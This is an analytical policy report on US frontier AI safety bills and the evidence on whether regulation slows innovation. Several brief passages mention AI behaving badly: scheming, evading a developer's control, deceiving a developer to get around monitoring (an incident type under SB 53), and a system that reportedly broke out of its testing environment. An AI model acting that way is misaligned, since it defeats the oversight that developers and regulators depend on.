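# Arguments Against AI Safety Regulation in US Policy, and the Evidence for Them

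## The rules in dispute and the arguments against them

An AI safety rule is a legal duty on AI developers meant to prevent severe harm from their models. Rules on privacy, copyright or discrimination are separate, though politicians often argue about them together with safety rules. The threshold for severe harm depends on how the rule is written. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

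Such rules mostly bind frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. California and New York have passed such laws, but Congress has not. President Donald Trump and the Republican leaders of the House have resisted nearly every proposal for such a law, and quite a few Democrats have resisted particular proposals, all for quite different reasons.

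### Five kinds of rule

The mildest kind of rule requires a developer to publish its plan for handling severe risks and to report safety incidents to the government. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, works this way, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. The plan, usually called a safety framework, sets out which capabilities the developer would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it does if a test finds one. The developer sets the thresholds, and under SB 53 it also decides whether to release a model.

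A company can publish a good plan and then not follow it, which is the case for outside audits. Illinois took this step in its SB 315, and IAPP's *A view from DC* treats the audits as the main difference between that bill and the California and New York laws. The FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Its duties grow with the size of the company, as Representative Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lays out:

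- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- A company that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years must publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it complies.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the company must also retain an "independent verification organization", a private body that the Commerce Department licenses.

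The verification organization has a harder job than the auditor, who checks whether the company followed its framework. The organization must judge whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines as mitigation that leaves a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. It must report at least every six months. Fines for breaking these duties run up to $1 million per violation per day.

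Pre-release access rules require developers to let a government body or outside evaluator examine a model before the public gets it. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two versions. The first, July's Secure AI Act, would give the National Security Agency 21 days with a new model, including its weights (the model's numerical parameters). According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the agency could share advice but could not stop the release or order a fix. Warner took a stronger version to the Senate floor on 29 September. It would give a new AI Safety Board at least 45 days with each model and let the board set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

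The two approaches also differ in which models they cover. The July bill text from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification. The FRONTIER Act instead sets a threshold for the number of training operations, which the Commerce Department may raise but not lower. A dangerous model trained with fewer operations than the threshold would meet Warner's definition but not the FRONTIER Act's.

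A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, falls between access and permission. The Energy Department would test models above the same 10²⁶ threshold for risks such as loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers could not deploy such a model without taking part.

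The FRONTIER Act would give the government a narrow power to block a model outright. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of such a risk. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would carry the burden of proof, and could challenge a final order in federal court. Republican Senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, have discussed a broader measure with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the senators' draft. The draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and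 let the government stop the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development in the meantime.

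An objection to one of these rules may not apply to another. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that on 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China". That is a serious objection to the Sanders bill, but it barely applies to a yearly audit, which doesn't stop anyone from training a model. A critic who uses the China argument against audits has to show that they take enough time or talent to threaten that edge, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Objections from people who want stricter rules also depend on the rule in question. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that the FRONTIER Act leaves AI companies to weigh for themselves whether to release a high-risk model. That complaint would not apply to a law that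 required government approval for release.

### Federal policy since January 2025

Trump repealed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Among many other things, the October 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. In the summer of 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate rejected the attempt 99 to 1. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, a strategy for speeding up AI development and removing rules that hinder it. Senator Ted Cruz followed in September with a "light-touch" framework and a draft bill that would let companies ask for two-year waivers from federal regulations, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

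In the spring of 2026, concern about hacking led the administration to move slightly toward regulation. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the big banks to warn them about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software. The White House prepared an order on vetting such models, but Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before it was due. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* that Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

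Executive Order 14409, issued in early June, invites companies to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, but they can decline. By August, five Democratic senators were complaining about how the administration applied it. In a letter summarised by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they called the oversight of new models unpredictable and the standards opaque. A voluntary scheme can evidently produce some of the uncertainty that critics expect from mandatory ones.

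Obernolte and Trahan released the first draft of their bill, the Great American AI Act, in the same week as the June order. The draft would have preempted (overridden with federal law) state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, preempts a narrower set of state rules, those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but with no end date.

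The sharpest dispute so far came in September 2026. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke up about existential risks from their companies' products. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Trump answered on social media that the whole issue was a "hoax" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said the companies could police themselves.

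The Senate bill did not appear. On 29 September, at the White House, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external checks. That same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass the 45-day bill by unanimous consent, but Cruz blocked it by objecting. Talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had meanwhile stalled, both senators told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A few days later, news broke of a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and Clayton described preventing overregulation as part of the job (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). If the 120 days began in early October, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

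Democrats then won both the House and the Senate in the November elections (News From The States, *Democrats, industry groups press for immigration changes post-midterms*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The table gives the last known step for each of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Kind of rule | Last known step |
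|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Frameworks, audits, emergency suspension | In House committee since July; Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing as a condition of deployment | Sponsors asked Senate leaders for a vote in September |
| Secure AI Act (S. 5061) | Warner (D) | 21 days' access, no approval needed | Introduced in July |
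| AI Safety Board bill | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | 45 days' access, enforceable standards | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Duty of care, power to block release | Talks at a standstill in late September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban and pause | Introduced in September |

Trahan's November announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised that full bill text would follow, so at least the FRONTIER Act looks set to return. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the new Congress. Before the vote, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats took the House. The main obstacles remain, since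 most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto any that pass Congress.

### Who opposes what

Republicans disagree about federal AI safety rules. Trump and Johnson come close to opposing them in principle. Cruz's position is less clear. He blocked Warner's bill, partly because he said it gave too much authority to a board and to the Commerce Department, but he also helped write a draft that would let the government stop a release. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write its own rules first, with Congress perhaps turning some of them into law later.

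Newsom is the best-known Democratic opponent of a particular rule. In September 2024, a year before signing SB 53, he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to build in a way to shut them down and made the developers liable in court for serious failures. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for covering models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting. Representative Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco had also opposed the bill. In the current debate, Democrats object mainly to preemption. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and in line to chair it, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Some researchers who favour regulation share this concern. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, advised against passing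 the June draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

Several Republicans want binding rules. Hawley has called for mandatory testing before deployment on national security grounds and says industry-led evaluations are not enough. Jay Obernolte supported the failed 2025 attempt to remove state AI laws with almost nothing to replace them. He now argues, in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), that oversight of the largest developers would protect the public and give companies clear rules. Two other Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, joined him on the FRONTIER Act. Houchin pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Nathaniel Moran of Texas is working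 with Lieu on a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a kill switch bill in the Senate, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Six arguments and three questions

Opponents of AI safety rules tend to combine several arguments. In his floor speech against Warner's bill, Cruz cited the burden of differing state laws, the race with China, and the danger of legislating "hastily". The case against the rules consists of six separate claims.

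1. Rules slow innovation, because money and staff time that go into compliance do not go into better models.
2. Rules that slow American developers give away the lead, meaning the months by which the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones.
3. When each state writes its own law, companies face a patchwork of differing duties that costs more than any one of them is worth.
4. It is too early, since nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write rules that will not soon look mistaken.
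5. Existing law, together with what the companies have promised voluntarily, already does the job.
6. Those who ask for rules stand to gain from them, above all large developers whose smaller rivals could not afford to comply, so their warnings deserve less trust.

Testing any of these claims against evidence requires knowing which rule it concerns, what the rule is being compared with, and how to measure the effect. For example, the claim that Warner's 45 days would slow American AI is about pre-release access and doesn't extend to audits or bans. The size of the delay depends heavily on what companies would do without the rule. For a company that already gives the government its models 30 days ahead under Trump's order, the longer access period would add at most 15 days, and for one that spends six or seven weeks on final testing anyway, it might add none. "Slow" could mean later release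 dates, less spending on research, fewer new companies or a shorter lead over China. A rule could delay a release by two weeks and leave the other three unchanged.

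## Whether safety rules reduce innovation

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, described the speech as a rebuke to Europe's efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance also credited America's "open regulatory environment" for its unmatched spending on research, in a passage reprinted by VOA, the US government broadcaster.

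The rest of the administration has taken the same position. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". On the day of the voluntary accord in September 2026, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026).

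At a Senate hearing that IAPP covered, Senator Ted Cruz said that audits, risk assessments and regulatory certifications threaten to burden start-ups and developers "with heavy compliance costs". In remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said that the American and European economies were virtually the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributed the difference to technology and shale energy, and he believes heavy regulation killed Europe's tech industry.

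The innovation argument against safety rules has three premises: the rules raise costs or cause delay, the cost or delay reduces research or keeps new companies out, and the resulting loss is greater than the harm the rules prevent. The second premise is needed because a rule that only lowers profits does not reduce innovation.

Critics have good reason to think that even a small loss of innovation matters, because most of the benefit of a new technology goes to people other than its inventor. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. If AI follows the same pattern, a rule that costs a developer $1 in forgone profit could cost everyone else far more. According to *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025), the officials behind the AI Action Plan believe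 that faster AI progress will bring huge economic growth and scientific breakthroughs, and that excessive caution therefore does more harm than good.

The same arithmetic applies to harm, because most victims of a disaster would not be the developer's shareholders. A rule that costs society $500 million a year, counting lost innovation, pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point. Nobody can measure that change with any confidence, so people who agree on everything else in this section can still disagree about the rule.

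Some supporters of regulation deny the first two premises. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that complaints about AI companies being held back were "simply not true" and cited their record valuations (Insurance Journal, 2025). This is weak evidence because Branch was speaking in September 2025, before any American law on frontier AI safety was in force, so the valuations couldn't reflect the effects of one.

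### What counts as innovation

Innovation means a new or better product or method that people use. Economists can't count it directly, so they use stand-ins, each of which misses something. Research spending measures effort, whether or not it produces anything. Counts of start-ups and venture capital deals measure how easily newcomers can enter. Patent counts measure inventions but miss those that companies keep secret, as software companies often do. Counts of new products give a trivial app the same weight as a very useful one. Welfare, meaning how much better off people are, matters most, but economists can only estimate it with models that rest on many assumptions.

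Different measures of innovation can move in opposite directions. A rule that requires expensive testing might raise research spending and reduce the number of products. A study that finds fewer start-ups therefore doesn't establish that research fell, or vice versa.

Rules can also change the direction of innovation without changing its rate. If a developer moves fifty researchers from making models more capable to finding out when models deceive users, its research budget stays the same. Whether this is a loss depends on which research the market would have neglected. The legal scholar Lev-Aretz and a co-author argue that markets often produce the wrong mix of innovations for society, and that sweeping claims about regulation and innovation are futile because the effect depends so much on how a rule is designed.

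### How a rule can slow innovation or speed it up

Compliance often has a fixed cost. A small company needs roughly the same legal advice as a large one but has fewer sales to pay for it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that differing state laws favour large technology companies with "armies of lawyers" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*).

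A rule that delays a product also delays the revenue from it, and in a fast-moving field a rival may have caught up by the time the product is released. Customers go without it in the meantime. Uncertainty can also do harm, even when a rule turns out to be mild. A company that can't tell what the regulator will accept may put off a project, and its investors may want a higher return or stay away.

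Rules can also help innovation. A clear rule can end companies' uncertainty about what the government will eventually demand. A bank or hospital may buy an AI system more readily if an outsider has checked it. A rule can also push companies toward useful research that they had no commercial reason to do.

Porter and van der Linde developed that last idea in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), arguing that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to discover better ways of working. Economists now distinguish two versions of this Porter hypothesis. The weak version is that rules stimulate some innovation, and the strong version is that this innovation more than covers the cost of complying.

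The evidence supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis fairly well. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) followed American manufacturing industries over time and found that research spending rose after compliance spending rose, but found little sign that patents did. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed two decades of such work and found fairly clear support for the weak version and mixed results for the strong one.

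An AI safety rule would probably lead to more safety research, as the weak version predicts. The claim that it would also make AI companies more competitive depends on the strong version, and the evidence for that isn't good enough to base a policy on.

### The French 50-employee threshold

The most careful estimate of how regulation affects innovation across a whole economy is in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, which studies French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. The paper uses this threshold to study what happens when growth brings a company under heavier rules.

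They found that the share of companies with patents falls sharply just below 50 employees, which they call an "innovation valley." They then looked at companies whose export markets had grown for reasons outside their control. Such growth normally leads to more patents, but it had a much smaller effect on companies just below the threshold. This test is stronger because it compares how companies respond to similar market growth and doesn't rely on small and large companies being alike in other ways.

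To get from the valley to a national figure, Aghion and colleagues treated the rules as a tax on the profits of every company above the threshold. In their model, such a tax, τ, multiplies the innovation of a large company by

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1))

where η describes how quickly research costs rise as a company tries to innovate more. They took η = 1.5 from earlier work, which makes the exponent 2. In the data, patents rise with company size about 5% less steeply above the threshold than below it, a ratio of 0.949. Solving (1 − τ)² = 0.949 gives a tax of about 2.6%. Put through the rest of the model, that tax lowers total innovation by 5.7% and France's yearly growth rate from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

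So even a modest burden can visibly reduce innovation, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the existence of the valley. The two slopes are 1.80 and 1.71, and given the standard errors that Aghion and colleagues report, the gap between them is smaller than its own standard error. When they allowed for this uncertainty, the middle half of their estimates of the loss ran from about 1% to 10% of innovation. Raising η to 2 lowers the estimated loss to 2.9%, while looking only at manufacturers that export raises it to about 15%.

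Aghion and colleagues found a decline only in incremental patents, which make small improvements. Radical patents, which they identified by later citations and the novelty of the text, did not fall. Their explanation is that a company with a big idea expects to grow far past 50 employees anyway, so the threshold hardly affects its decision to innovate.

### Venture capital and apps after the GDPR

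The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the best-studied rule on digital technology. It took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Many critics have it in mind when they warn about Europe, although it isn't a safety rule.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from 2014 to 2019. They measured how much the gap between the two changed after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, a method that removes any trend the two regions share. The monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. First funding rounds, which get a new company started, fell by 17.8%.

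The pattern across companies is consistent with the law having caused the fall. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports a fall of about 31% for companies that depend heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. Deals in consumer businesses began to fall in 2016, when the EU adopted the law, two years before anyone had to comply. This suggests that investors were reacting to expected costs and uncertainty.

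But comparing Europe with the United States can overstate Europe's loss, because deals that move to the United States also raise the American total. Suppose that each has 100 deals and the law moves ten of Europe's to the United States. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but its total is now 18% below the American one. This is less of a worry because Jia and colleagues got a similar result when they compared Europe with the rest of the world. The effect was largest in the first six months, and they warn that the results are hard to generalise to other laws.

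In a follow-up with Mario Leccese, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to American deals, and the amount invested by 13.2%. For European investors, the estimated falls were 13.0% and 4.5%, neither statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals as junior partners to European investors, presumably because a local partner understood the law better. The NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) puts the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and notes that the decline eased over time. The Data Catalyst Institute supported two of the four researchers.

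In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and they found that the rate of new apps entering the store fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to enter, they estimated that consumers got about a third less value from apps as a result.

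These numbers are probably too high. Responding to the study, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that it has no comparison group of apps not affected by the law. Any other change in the app store around May 2018 would therefore look like an effect of the GDPR, and they think other changes may explain the departures better. The estimate of consumer losses depends on the same data, so it has the same problem. It also leaves out the value of privacy, although apps did become less intrusive, according to the NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*.

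The venture capital results are good evidence for the first two premises, even if one discounts the app study. A broad law with heavy fines and unclear requirements discouraged investment in young companies, at least for a year or two. Nobody knows how many of those companies would have produced anything valuable.

### Medical devices

The GDPR did not make companies wait for permission. American medical device rules do, which makes them a closer match for proposals to test AI models before release. (Drug approval, the more famous case, comes up later in the report.)

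Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied high-risk devices such as heart implants. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed it. By Stern's rough estimate, a delay of that length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, as one would expect if a long wait strains their finances more.

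Approval times depended little on how novel the technology was, and they fell substantially once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published objective guidelines for a type of device. Much of the delay came from the regulator and the company working out what counts as adequate proof, which a regulator can fix without lowering its standards.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers examined what happened when the FDA moved certain types of medical device into a lower risk class with lighter requirements. Those types had more and better inventions, more new companies and lower prices than similar devices that were not moved. Injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably rise, and for some types they fell, perhaps because companies that lose the legal protection of federal approval are easier to sue and so take more care.

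This is the best evidence in the section for Cruz's side, because it covers safety as well as innovation. Its main limit is that the FDA chose to deregulate devices whose long records made them look safe, and a new frontier model has no such record. The result supports easing rules once experience shows that they are unnecessary, but it is much weaker evidence on whether to have them at the start.

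### Early evidence on AI rules

Studies of AI rules themselves are scarce, and their findings conflict. Comparisons of Europe with other regions after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 show a relative fall in new AI start-ups, but no lasting change in approvals of AI medical devices. Such comparisons are difficult because ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the proposal and set off an investment boom centred on San Francisco. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) puts AI's share of the world's venture capital at nearly half. Europe would have fallen behind the United States on this measure even without the proposal.

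The latest investment figures can support either side. Private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025, up 83% from the year before, according to S&P Global (2026). The number of deals fell from 438 to 392, so the average deal about doubled, from roughly $8 million to $17 million. This could mean that rules are driving out small companies or that AI has become more expensive to build everywhere, and there is no way to tell which without a comparison group.

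### Europe's lag and its causes

Europe has few large technology companies and fewer frontier developers, which critics of regulation treat as proof that rules reduce innovation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025), Vance warned Europeans in Paris that they were "late to the race" because of their rules. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames the same problem on many layers of restrictive policy.

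Cruz's comparison of the two economies exaggerates the gap. It uses market exchange rates, and most of the difference disappears after adjusting for prices. The American population has also grown by about 30% since 1993, far faster than Europe's, and Britain has left the EU. Still, Cruz is right that technology accounts for much of the American advantage in productivity. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, reached the same conclusion in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission.

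It is harder to show that regulation caused Europe's lag. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia and the best-known sceptic, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe lags for more basic reasons: it lacks a single digital market, has underdeveloped capital markets, punishes failure through its bankruptcy laws, and does too little to attract talent from abroad.

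The order of events favours Bradford. Amazon, Google and Facebook all started between 1994 and 2004, well before the GDPR. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 forbade member states to require prior authorisation for online services, contrary to Cruz's claim that Europe chose "prior approval" for the internet. The US also took the lead in frontier AI before the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models only began in August 2025. European rules mostly apply to any company that sells in Europe. An American company with European customers has to obey the GDPR, so the law can't easily explain why companies choose to start in California.

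One decent reply is that Europe regulated data before the GDPR, through a 1995 privacy directive. Jia and colleagues cite Goldfarb and Tucker, who found that European privacy rules made online advertising less effective. Since advertising paid for much of the early internet, this could have held European companies back when it mattered most.

Privacy rules may also have caused part of Europe's shortage of capital by driving American investors away. The follow-up study by Jia and colleagues allows an estimate of how much. European venture funds have raised about $794 billion less than American ones since 2013, or around $70 billion a year. The lost American investment of $1.6 billion a year is about 2% of that. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and the 2% leaves out anything that European investors held back. But the GDPR's effect would have to be many times larger than the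 measured one to account for much of the gap.

Draghi takes a position between the two camps. He counts about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and treats this as a serious obstacle, especially for young companies. He also emphasises scarce risk capital, separate national markets, and industrial electricity prices two to three times those in America, which are a large handicap for running data centres. Draghi does not say what share of the lag each cause explains, so any precise split is a guess. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, goes further in Bradford's direction and argues that the AI Act could reduce Europe's reliance on American technology if capital markets are also reformed. There is little evidence so far for this prediction.

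My reading of this evidence in plain terms would be that regulation is a real but secondary cause of Europe's lag.

 The measurable damage came from a broad law that reached companies of every size.

### What carries over to a few very large developers

Most of the proposals before Congress are much narrower than the GDPR, which applies to nearly any business that handles personal data. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits would apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Its provisions on verification organizations would apply only to a higher tier of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. A typical start-up would have no duties under the act, so the 26% fall in venture deals is a poor guide to its likely effects.

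Safety rules could still affect start-ups indirectly in two ways. Investors in a start-up that hopes to build frontier models will consider the rules it would face, and the FRONTIER Act requires transparency reports from anyone who trains a large enough model, whatever their revenue. Companies that build products on someone else's model would also have to wait if a rule delayed its release. With the GDPR, small companies similarly depended on large platforms' plans for complying, which many platforms announced only at the last minute.

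The French result applies only partly to AI developers. A company with 49 employees can avoid the French rules by not hiring, and loses little by doing so. A developer that already pays for yearly audits and is just short of the $5 billion tier would have to give up far more than the price of a verification organization to stay below it. About 80% of the French loss comes from companies innovating less at a given size, because the economic model treats regulation as a tax that grows with profit. An audit is closer to a flat fee. It barely changes what the developer gains from a better AI model, so it gives little reason to do less research. Audits could still slow research if the people who must prepare for them are the same scarce researchers who would otherwise improve the AI model.

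The finding that radical innovation was not harmed may not hold for AI. French labour law applies regardless of how novel a company's product is, whereas Senator Warner's July bill defines the models it covers by what they can do, so its burden would fall on the most capable models, not minor ones.

The medical device studies matter most for rules that make developers wait before a release, such as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Warner's 45 days. A seven-month wait, like the one Stern measured, would be very damaging in a field where developers release new models several times a year. Stern's work also suggests that regulators could shorten the wait by publishing in advance the requirements a model must meet. The FRONTIER Act's test, whether a model's expected benefits exceed its catastrophic risk, is far less specific than that. The act uses this test in a six-monthly report, where vagueness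 does less harm than it would in a decision that a company needs before it can release a model.

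## What frontier AI rules cost the companies they cover

Three laws offer a more direct test of the cost argument than studies of privacy or labour law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Each sets specific tasks for developers, and one can at least try to estimate what those tasks cost.

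### The duties

Under State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. With each new model of that size, it must publish a short report covering such things as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. If it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must do four more things:

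- Publish a safety framework, follow it, review it yearly, and explain any material change within 30 days.
- Add to each model's report a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months.
- Give employees an anonymous way to raise safety concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

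Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports should be rare, because most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

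New York's law was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's. The two states now require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main differences are New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. Those rules have not been written yet, and the cost of the law depends partly on them.

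The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, and it has no exemption for companies with low revenue. Developers above the threshold must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Most do this by signing a code of practice. According to a comparison by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, the code covers much the same dangers as the state laws plus "harmful manipulation", and it also requires a safety framework. Californian reports go on a public website, whereas EU disclosures go to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

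| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ for the safety duties |
| Revenue needed for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Public and binding | Same as California | Required of those who sign the code |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | Deadline depends on severity |
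| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the three makes a developer wait for a government's approval before it releases a model.

### What companies already did

Companies were doing much of this work before the laws passed. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently. Anthropic wrote in a letter of support that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). These companies also publish a "system card" with each major model, a long document on its abilities and risks. SB 53 accepts a system card in place of a separate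 transparency report.

For such a company, the new work is mostly the quarterly summaries, a process for reporting incidents, the channel for employees, and legal review of it all. Legal review matters because the company can now be fined for breaking its own framework.

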